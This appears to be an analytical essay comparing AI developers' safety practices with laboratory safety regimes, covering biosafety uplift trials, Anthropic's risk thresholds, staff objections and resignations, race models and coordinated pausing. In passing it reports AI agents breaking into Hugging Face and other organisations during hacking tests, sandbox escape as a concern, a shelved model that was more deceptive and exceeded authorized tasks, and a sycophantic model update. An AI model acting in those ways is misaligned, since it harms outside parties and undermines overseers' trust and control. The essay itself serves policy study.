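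AI makes the problem worse, because a safety case can address only the dangers that somebody has thought of. If OpenAI had written one for its hacking tests in the spring of 2026, the case might have covered an agent escaping from its sandbox but missed a thousand agents sharing notes on a message board. A fixed list of controls has the same limitation, so this is no reason to go back to one. A safety case at least puts its assumptions in writing, where a reviewer can challenge them, but that helps only if the reviewer is competent and free to reject the case.

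### How much help is "significant"?

Even for a well-known danger, the threshold is difficult to measure. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include the leading developers. Its brief *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* found that companies had converged on asking whether a model significantly helps people with little scientific training to obtain, make or use a biological weapon, compared with the other resources they could find. Researchers call this extra help "uplift".

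Companies had not agreed on what "significant" means, so each had to use its own judgment. They also chose different baselines. As of May 2025, Anthropic compared its models with the online resources of 2023 and OpenAI with the tools of 2021, while Amazon used whatever else was publicly available. Updated and fixed baselines both cause problems that an inspector measuring a gas against a limit of 100 parts per million does not have. If the baseline is updated over time, each new model may seem to add little even as the total danger grows, while a fixed baseline eventually goes out of date.

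Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured uplift in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone, with AI tools blocked, or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

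The tasks represented the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, and the product was a harmless virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus, a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI seemed most useful for growing cells. About 69% of the AI group succeeded at this, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the AI group finished about six days sooner on average. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. For assembling DNA, however, the models often suggested the wrong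 sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial does not show that the models were harmless, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Its results are compatible with AI reducing the success rate to a quarter of what it was without AI, or multiplying it by 2.6. When the team later pooled all the tasks, its best estimate was that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range still included no benefit. Specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without it, so expert judgment was a poor substitute for the experiment.

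Real attackers would face obstacles that the trial removed, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the separate steps. But they might also have more than eight weeks to work and more practice with AI than the participants, who received four hours of training. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating the result as a worst case. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, though funders had no authority over how the team designed or ran it.

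Speed is another limitation. Two newer models came out before the participants had finished, and the results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session. The models in the trial are now well over a year old. A trial like this can show how much computer-based tests overstate a model's usefulness in the lab, but it cannot classify a new model in time for its release.

### Anthropic's judgments of November 2026

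Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known weapons capable of causing a catastrophe. It reaches the higher one if it could stand in for one of the few hundred specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic already treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, according to its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026).

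In November the company judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher one. Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. His doubt is reasonable, because nobody can hire a few hundred world-leading specialists for a controlled trial, so testers must rely on substitutes for the real task.

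The threshold for AI-accelerated research looks easier to measure because it contains a number. A model meets it if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold also applies if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. In the policy's example, computing power and efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, one year brings two years of progress, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

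Although the threshold is numerical, Anthropic had trouble applying it. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. So it published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, much as a laboratory unsure of a hazard's class assumes the more dangerous one. In April it clarified that doubling researchers' productivity would not count as doubling progress. In July it decided that the threshold would not apply if AI were only offsetting a slowdown from other causes.

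On November 5 METR, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI's help with the research. The estimate did not settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, which concerns progress in overall capability relative to the rate before AI contributed much. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

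Anthropic classified a danger before building the models that would pose it, as a laboratory would, but it relied on a forecast instead of a known property. Outsiders cannot easily check that forecast because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up too.

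## Who is exposed to the harm, and who can stop the work?

Berkeley Lab can rely on the chemist's own account of the hazards in her work partly because she could be hurt herself. Such self-interest makes laboratory rules much more effective, since the person running an experiment is always there and an inspector can't be. An engineer who trains a model at an AI company has much less of this motive, because most of the people the model could harm are strangers elsewhere.

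### A worked example: what exposure is worth

Suppose a precaution would reduce the expected loss from a harm by *L*, the size of the harm multiplied by the drop in its probability. Someone who bears a share *s* of that loss and considers only her own interests will pay at most *s* × *L* for the precaution. Everyone at risk, taken together, would benefit from buying it at any price below *L*.

Suppose the precaution lowers the chance of a fatal accident by one in a million, and each person at risk would pay $10 for that (these figures are invented). The accident at the bench would kill the chemist and one colleague, while the one at the AI company would kill all eight billion people alive, including the engineer.

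| | Chemist | AI engineer |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk | 2 | 8 billion |
| Expected loss prevented (*L*) | $20 | $80 billion |
| Her share (*s*) | 0.5 | 1 in 8 billion |
| Most she would pay for her own sake (*s* × *L*) | $10 | $10 |

The two women are equally afraid for their own lives, so each would pay $10 for the precaution. That is half of what it is worth at the lab bench but a tiny fraction of its worth at the AI company. The engineer would turn down a $1,000 precaution worth $80 billion to humanity. For smaller harms, such as a break-in at another firm, she isn't among the victims, so her share of the harm is close to zero.

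Her pay may also reward her for taking the risk. If she owns $5 million of company stock and expects a delay to lower its price by 2%, she expects the delay to cost her $100,000. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, gave up this kind of stake when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, and said he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up" the company's valuation. He still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

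The example leaves out conscience, and most engineers would pay far more than $10 to avoid killing strangers. It also assumes that people know how large the danger is and are free to act on it, which is often untrue in university laboratories.

### Accidents in university laboratories

On December 29, 2008, Sheharbano Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), was working with a large quantity of *tert*-butyllithium, a chemical that catches fire in air. It spilled and set her clothes alight. She suffered second- and third-degree burns over 40% of her body and died three weeks later.

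*A review and critique of academic lab safety research* (Ménard and Trant, 2020) describes what had gone wrong. Sangji wore no lab coat, had not clamped the bottle, and used a plastic syringe although the manufacturer's instructions specified glass. Her supervisor knew she had little experience of working independently but had not trained her to handle such chemicals. A more senior researcher who may have given her general guidance did not believe he had ever read the instructions. The university had no official rule requiring protective equipment. In the previous 14 months, it had also failed to tell the state regulator about two similar accidents in which students without proper protection suffered burns and cuts.

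Sangji bore nearly all of the physical harm, so her share *s* was close to 1, but this did not protect her. People act on the loss they expect, and nobody had taught her how large the loss could be. Her supervisor and the university could have prevented the harm cheaply with training and a lab coat, but they were not in physical danger themselves. Exposure does most to prevent accidents when the person in danger also understands the danger and controls the precautions.

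Surveys suggest that many exposed researchers are careless. In a Canadian pilot study of 56 laboratory staff, 88% said safety was a high priority in their laboratories, but 27% never assessed the risks before starting work and only 40% always wore protective equipment. In a survey of 2,400 scientists, 30% had witnessed an injury serious enough to need medical attention. Across three studies, 25% to 38% of participants had had an accident or injury that their supervisor never heard about.

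Ménard and Trant cite a comparison in which 18% of academic researchers said they assessed risks, compared with 43% in industry and 36% in government. Academics were also the least likely to wear lab coats and eye protection. Researchers in all three settings handle chemicals themselves, so exposure alone is unlikely to explain the gap. A plausible explanation is that industry and government employers insist more on precautions, although the three groups may also have been doing different work.

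This evidence has serious limits. Nobody has compiled a full count of academic accidents. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board had listed 120 in research laboratories since 2001, with 96 serious injuries and three deaths, but these were only the accidents severe enough that universities had to report them. The surveys rely on self-reports, which probably make people look more careful than they are. Ménard and Trant found no research on whether people who value safety behave more safely.

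The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Translating Industrial Lab Safety Practices to Academia* says that universities may have fewer serious accidents than industry because academic work is smaller in scale and intermittent. It adds that an institution that has never had a serious accident has little reason to improve. The same is true of an AI developer that has never had a catastrophe.

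No study has compared these researchers with similar people who faced no danger, so exposure may still improve safety. But the evidence shows that exposure is not enough, and AI developers would be wrong to assume that self-preservation keeps laboratories safe.

### Stopping work and disagreeing at the national laboratories

Workers at the national laboratories have rights and duties to stop dangerous work, in addition to their own interest in avoiding harm. Stop-work authority lets workers halt a dangerous task without first getting a manager's permission, and Berkeley Lab requires its workers to do so when a control has failed. The Department of Energy's worker safety rule, issued in 2006, let workers refuse a task if they reasonably believed it put them at imminent risk of death or serious injury and there was no time to use the normal channels. It also let them stop work that exposed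 other employees to serious hazards. The rule is a federal regulation, so the department could not change it simply by revising its internal directives, dozens of which it revised in 2026.

A right to stop work suits an emergency, such as a leaking valve. It is less useful for a technical disagreement, such as when an engineer calculates that a ventilation system is too weak and her manager's expert calculates that it is adequate. Neither has broken a rule, so there is no misconduct to report. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Differing Professional Opinions for Technical Issues* (2011) created a formal process for such disputes about the environment, safety and health, which employees could use only after trying the ordinary routes.

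Fermilab removed the order establishing that process from its contract on August 18, 2026, and lists no direct successor. The contract still includes the department's employee concerns program, a more general channel for complaints. One laboratory's contract does not show whether the department has abolished the process everywhere. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Scientific Integrity* (2026), a revised order that Fermilab adopted the same day, has rules for staff who express personal opinions on policy, but those rules do not require anyone to resolve a technical dispute.

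These channels also work only if people dare to use them. Berkeley Lab describes the department's aim as a "safety conscious work environment", in which employees can take concerns to managers or a regulator without fear of retaliation. The unreported accidents at universities suggest that this is hard to achieve. If a quarter or more of researchers have been in an accident that their supervisor never heard about, many people will also keep quiet about a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

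### What staff at AI developers can do

Anthropic lets employees report possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously or by name. They can choose among several recipients, including the officer responsible for the policy and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, a board member must be among the recipients. The company promises to investigate promptly, protect the person who reported from retaliation and update the board every quarter. It also says it will not use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of a company, to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns.

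Employees can object only to what they know about, so access to information matters as much as the reporting channel. Anthropic promises to share its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, who could then notice if the public version leaves out something important.

California's SB 53 adds legal protection by barring developers from punishing certain employees who warn the state attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's own requirements. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another role has to rely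 on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report illegal conduct, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

Anthropic's reporting process has a similar gap. It handles breaches of the policy, so it offers little to an employee who thinks the company is following a policy that is too weak. It also gives her no authority to halt a training run while someone looks into her complaint. The expert testers who had doubts about OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update could also object, but the company overruled them.

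### Resigning

Employees who cannot stop the work can resign. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Coxon announced his resignation on September 8, 2026, in posts that reached more than 100 million people overnight. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of caring more about beating their rivals than safety. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan. Senior staff at Anthropic, at least, can evidently criticize the company in public and keep their jobs.

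Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would eventually lead it to "skip steps in the oversight process". Because he did not accuse the company of breaking its rules, a channel for reporting breaches would have given investigators nothing to examine.

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped write its framework for handling severe risks and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models. In an essay published on October 3, he criticized the company's reliance on "iterative deployment", or releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. He wanted safeguards closer to those in nuclear power and aviation, and wrote that "the time for trial and error is over", according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial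 and error is over’* (2026).

OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It had paused training after the attack on Hugging Face. But that pause is an example of what Robinson was criticizing, because the company strengthened its controls only after outsiders were harmed. The reply also leaves OpenAI to decide when to slow down.

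Several other people in safety and ethics roles left OpenAI that summer, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar (Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026). People change jobs for many reasons, so these departures are not evidence of protest unless those who left say they resigned in protest.

On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked everyone who puts safety first to follow Coxon's example. In *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), he argued that safety teams are not slowing a dangerous race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of releasing the next model. He recalled from his own career how easy it is to believe whatever lets you keep doing work you love. He also quoted Coxon's account of colleagues who had accepted that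 the race would happen and tried only to make their own part as safe as possible.

Bengio concedes that employees have real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that the public lacks. This objection is stronger than he allows. An employee who resigns can no longer read the unredacted risk report or notice that a monitor has failed, and her replacement may worry less than she did. One departure probably does little to slow a company, unless it draws as much attention as Coxon's. Many departures at once might slow it considerably, but nobody can count on that when deciding whether to leave. Bengio also has a stake in the question, because he runs LawZero, a non-profit developer of safer AI that wants to hire these employees. That stake doesn't make him wrong, and LawZero gives those who leave somewhere to continue the work.

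### Can a right to object replace exposure to the harm?

Exposure to a hazard gives people a reason to be careful, but they also need a way to act on their concerns, which a right to object provides. Sangji's own safety depended on avoiding a fire, but she lacked the training to see the danger. Coxon and Robinson saw a danger and cared about it, but neither could stop the work. At an AI developer, a right to object can therefore partly substitute for exposure, provided that enough of the staff care about strangers. The resignations show that some do, but not how many others had doubts and kept quiet.

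The right is worth little unless it includes the power to pause something. Suppose a training run uses 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, so a half-hour pause costs $100,000 (the figures are again invented). An engineer sees an alert that has a 1% chance of being real, and if it is real, pausing now would prevent $50 million of harm to other companies. The pause prevents an expected loss of $500,000, five times what it costs. But 99 times out of 100 the alert is false, and she can be blamed for wasting $100,000. Unless the company protects her from blame for reasonable false alarms, and not only for pauses that prove justified, she has a strong reason to let the run continue.

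AI developers could copy this part of laboratory practice now. Anyone who sees a model go beyond the limits of a test could be allowed to pause the run, and someone other than the run's manager could decide whether to restart it. The national laboratories' process for technical disputes is also worth copying, even if the laboratories are giving it up. An expert tester who thought a model was unsafe could then insist on a written answer from someone outside the product team before launch.

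These rights would still do little about Coxon's main worry. A chemist's right to stop an experiment that is going wrong does not let her shut down a whole field of research she thinks is reckless. The people in danger are different too. A laboratory worker who stops a task is often protecting herself or a colleague in the same room. Hugging Face and the other organizations that the models broke into in 2026 had no way to stop the tests, and most did not know that any were taking place. An employee can object on behalf of outsiders like these only as long as she notices the danger, cares about it and keeps her job.

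## What does commercial competition do to safety rules?

If a worker at a national laboratory cannot persuade her managers that an experiment is dangerous, the Department of Energy can still overrule them. The department owns the site and hires a contractor to run it. It writes its safety orders into the contract, pays a yearly fee that depends partly on performance, and can choose another operator when the contract ends.

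In February 2014 a drum of nuclear waste from Los Alamos National Laboratory burst in an underground repository in New Mexico. The packers had used an organic cat litter to absorb liquid, and the litter reacted with nitrate salts in the waste. About 20 workers received small doses of radiation, and the repository stopped taking waste for about three years. The Department of Energy cut the lab operator's fee for that year by about 90% and later opened the contract to other bidders. A new operator took over in November 2018, although the University of California belonged to both the old and new operating consortia.

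The department could punish the operator without closing the laboratory, because the fee is the operator's profit and public money pays for the research separately. The department also puts similar safety orders into its other laboratories' contracts, so a laboratory that takes a precaution does not fall behind one that skips it.

An AI company depends on investors, who want a return, and customers, who can switch to a better model within a day. Both are more likely to punish a company for being slow than for being unsafe, because they notice a late product at once but may never learn of a weak safeguard.

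Anthropic has tried to create an internal substitute for the sponsor. According to GovAI, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, must approve the risk report whenever Anthropic justifies a release partly by how little the model adds to the danger from competitors' models. But the chief executive and the officer responsible for the safety policy can propose changes to that policy, and the board can approve them after consulting the trust, whereas the operator of a national laboratory cannot rewrite its contract without the department.

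### Laboratories race too

Scientists also compete, because the first team to publish a result gets most of the credit, which helps it win the next grant. The two H5N1 teams reached similar results at about the same time. In peacetime, though, it usually matters little to the sponsor which team wins.

In wartime, the sponsor of the research is itself competing with a rival. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) recount in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that in 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realized that a nuclear bomb might set fire to the atmosphere or the oceans and destroy all complex life. His calculations turned out to be flawed, but some worry remained until the first test in July 1945. The United States had built the bomb partly because it feared that Nazi Germany would do so first. Germany surrendered two months before the test, but the United States went ahead with it while the war with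 Japan continued.

The US government owned the Manhattan Project and could have stopped it at any time. The fourth condition therefore requires a sponsor that both has the power to stop the work and can bear the consequences of stopping it.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition could push developers to take risks that none of them wants. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability *c*, equally likely to be any value between 0 and µ, then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

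A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care which team wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is small, the teams have similar skills and cutting precautions is the main way to get ahead.

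Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then face the same choice and settle on the same *s*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team now lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, two things happen:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains ε × *se*/µ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and those wins are now riskier by ε, so it loses ε/*n*.

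Teams cut precautions until the gain from cutting further equals the loss, at a safety level of *s* = µ/(*en*). The chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(*en*). If µ is at least as large as *en*, cutting precautions never benefits a team, so every team chooses complete safety.

With two teams, µ = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses *s* = 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If one team cut its safety from 0.50 to 0.49, its chance of winning would rise by about one percentage point. Each extra win is worth 0.5 on average, so this would raise its expected payoff by about 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and the chance of disaster in those cases would be 0.01 higher, which would lower its expected payoff by 0.005. Neither team can do better by changing its choice alone. If both chose complete safety, each would still win half the time, but its expected payoff would be 0.5 instead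 of 0.25.

With five teams, safety falls to 1/5 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. A team in a crowded race seldom wins, so its own recklessness seldom harms it, but cutting precautions improves its chances of winning as much as before.

Better information can make the race more dangerous. Suppose both teams know that one leads by 0.3, and again *e* = 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its rival could overtake it by choosing slightly less than 0.2. The rival would accept a chance of disaster slightly above 80%, because losing is worth nothing to it. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its own safety to 0.3, the size of its lead. Two randomly chosen teams are one third apart on average, so the average chance of disaster is two thirds. The equations give these results for µ = 1:

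| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% |

Halving the enmity lowers the risk in every row, and enmity is easier to change than the technology. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. The percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. Each team in the model makes only one decision, so it cannot respond to its rivals.

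### What happens when rivals can respond

AI companies release several models a year and watch one another closely. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up or pause at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The firms race when the danger is low, but when it is high, racing is no longer in their interest and they can hold each other back without government intervention. When the danger is moderate, either outcome is possible.

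Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model, because a firm with hidden abilities can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Knowledge made the race more dangerous in the earlier result because each firm had only one move, so knowing a rival's position gave it a reason to gamble. When firms move many times, the same knowledge lets them respond if a rival breaks a truce. The newer model is closer to how AI companies behave, which strengthens the case for disclosing internal AI models. But its firms hold back only because a disaster would ruin them too, and a break-in at another company's servers would not ruin them.

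Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, distinguishes two reasons companies race. Each wants to arrive first, and each bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In his main example, three companies take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to serve their joint interest, they would take 69 months, and the chance would fall to about 4%.

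The race to be first accounts for 65% of the difference in danger on average, and for 44% if the starting chance of catastrophe is 25%. So even if someone found a way to make developers bear the harm they cause, that would solve only part of the problem. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario, and set the strength of competition so that the companies in his model would race at that speed. His results show how the two pressures interact but don't measure how dangerous AI is.

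There is less evidence from real people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants played a game of at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised that player's risk of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

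The researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that attitudes to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In a later analysis of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of this analysis. Because the researchers looked for these patterns after their predictions had failed, another experiment needs to confirm them. The game also put the risk on the player who took it, whereas much of the danger from AI falls on outsiders.

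### When safety research speeds up release

A company that tries to escape the race by making its technology safer can end up increasing the risk of disaster. Stafford and colleagues found this effect in a model of two rival states. As an invented example, suppose a developer can release a modest model with a 2% chance of causing a disaster or a more capable one with a 20% chance. It considers 20% too high, so it chooses the modest model. If researchers then reduce the more capable model's risk to 10%, the developer accepts that risk for the sake of winning and releases that model instead, so the chance of disaster rises from 2% to 10% even though the research succeeded.

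If the researchers had reduced the danger to 1%, everyone would be safer. The draft paper finds that past a certain point, further safety gains always lower the total risk. Developers reach that point sooner when rivals are more hostile, because hostile rivals need less encouragement to choose the riskier option. Hatz counts this among the new insights from combining ideas from nuclear arms races and patent races.

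The finding is a reason to combine safety research with limits on release, and Berkeley Lab shows one way to do so. It grades many hazards by what could happen if people ignored the controls, so a better fume hood does not reduce the number of people who must approve an experiment with toxic gas. An AI developer could likewise base the level of review on what a model could do without its safeguards.

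### Anthropic's promises come to depend on its competitors

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its 2023 commitment to pause training if its safety measures fell behind, as PC Gamer reported. Its revised policy separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Security at roughly level 4 on RAND's scale, meant to stop state hackers, moved to the recommendations.

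Anthropic explained that the overall danger depends on every developer. If one paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened. It still promises to delay a model in some situations, but these depend on its competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
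|---|---|
| It has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their protection, and delay if necessary |
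| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" here means able to automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. Anthropic announced in November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, which suggests that such a model may be near. The other half of the first situation is harder to satisfy, since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The second situation requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so one secretive or careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the promise. Anthropic feared that the least careful developers would set the pace, but under its new policy, whether its own promises apply depends on what those developers do.

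Critics accused Anthropic of breaking its word, but the policy had contained an escape clause from the start. According to GovAI, the 2023 clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended it to cases where any developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The clause was in a footnote, and Anthropic did not correct people who thought the promise was firm. The criticism is therefore fair on that point, and people who relied on the 2023 wording have the strongest case.

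Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, disliked the change at first but came to view it more favorably. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and preferred honesty to a promise the company would not keep. Under the old policy, Anthropic also had a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Under the new one, Anthropic publishes regular risk reports and can say that the danger is too high even if the company continues development. But a public warning does not reduce the danger, and Williams and Freund concede that it would attract less attention than a pause.

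They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Eleven companies had adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic's first one, and lawmakers in California, New York and Europe had built on them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls such imitation a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says competitors then usually become much more interested in that practice. The spread of safety frameworks supports his account, but companies can copy a weaker policy just as easily.

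### Two companies that slowed down

OpenAI held back a model even though its competitors were still releasing theirs. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on September 28, 2026 that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the *Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks.

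This is evidence that a safety rule can survive competition. OpenAI's practice had improved since 2025, when it released a sycophantic GPT-4o update despite expert testers' doubts. But this case was easy in some respects. A model that deceives users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and another accident two months after the Hugging Face attack became public would have badly hurt the company. The decision also delayed OpenAI's next model by only weeks, since it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A harder test is a model that customers would like despite its dangers. Anthropic faced a mild version of that test with Mythos 5, and later regretted picking the more usable model.

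Anthropic slowed down as well, postponing the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment work. It said no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American rivals are so close together (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company also paused the general release of new frontier models, and said the extra time had helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

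Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the abilities of later ones. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), which linked the shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic had begun selling shares to the public earlier that month. Its share price was up about 8% early on the day of the announcement, so investors did not immediately react badly, but one morning's trading is little evidence of how they would react to a longer delay.

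In Gan's model, restraint by one company achieves much less than a rule that applies to every company, because its rivals slow down less than it does. Even a company that halves the share of its computing power devoted to making models more capable reaches the same point only 4.1 months later in the model, after 22.1 months instead of 18, because its total computing power keeps growing.

### Coordinated pacing and antitrust law

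Many people inside the industry want developers to slow down together. Amodei called for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said after the Hugging Face attack that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). More than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a slowdown. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that they asked for the ability to slow down later, not for a slowdown now.

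*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, describes how such a scheme could work. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some work and notify the other developers, who would pause related work. They would all resume only after studying the danger and meeting agreed safety thresholds. A company that found a problem could therefore report it without losing ground to its rivals.

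Any such agreement needs a way to detect cheating. Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a slowdown would require several leading developers in different countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. It warned that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" (Quartz, 2026) and that a company that secretly continued could take the lead.

American antitrust law is another obstacle because it generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for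 safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

Customers have reason to be suspicious when companies agree to slow down together, because the companies can save money on computing while charging the same prices for older models. A good motive may not protect them in court. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the court rejected the defense that competition itself was harmful.

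A shared method for testing models is easier to defend than an agreement to limit the speed of development, because it leaves each company free to compete. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026, takes the first approach. It commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan expects the audits to lower the danger somewhat without slowing the race, since each company gains as much from speed as before.

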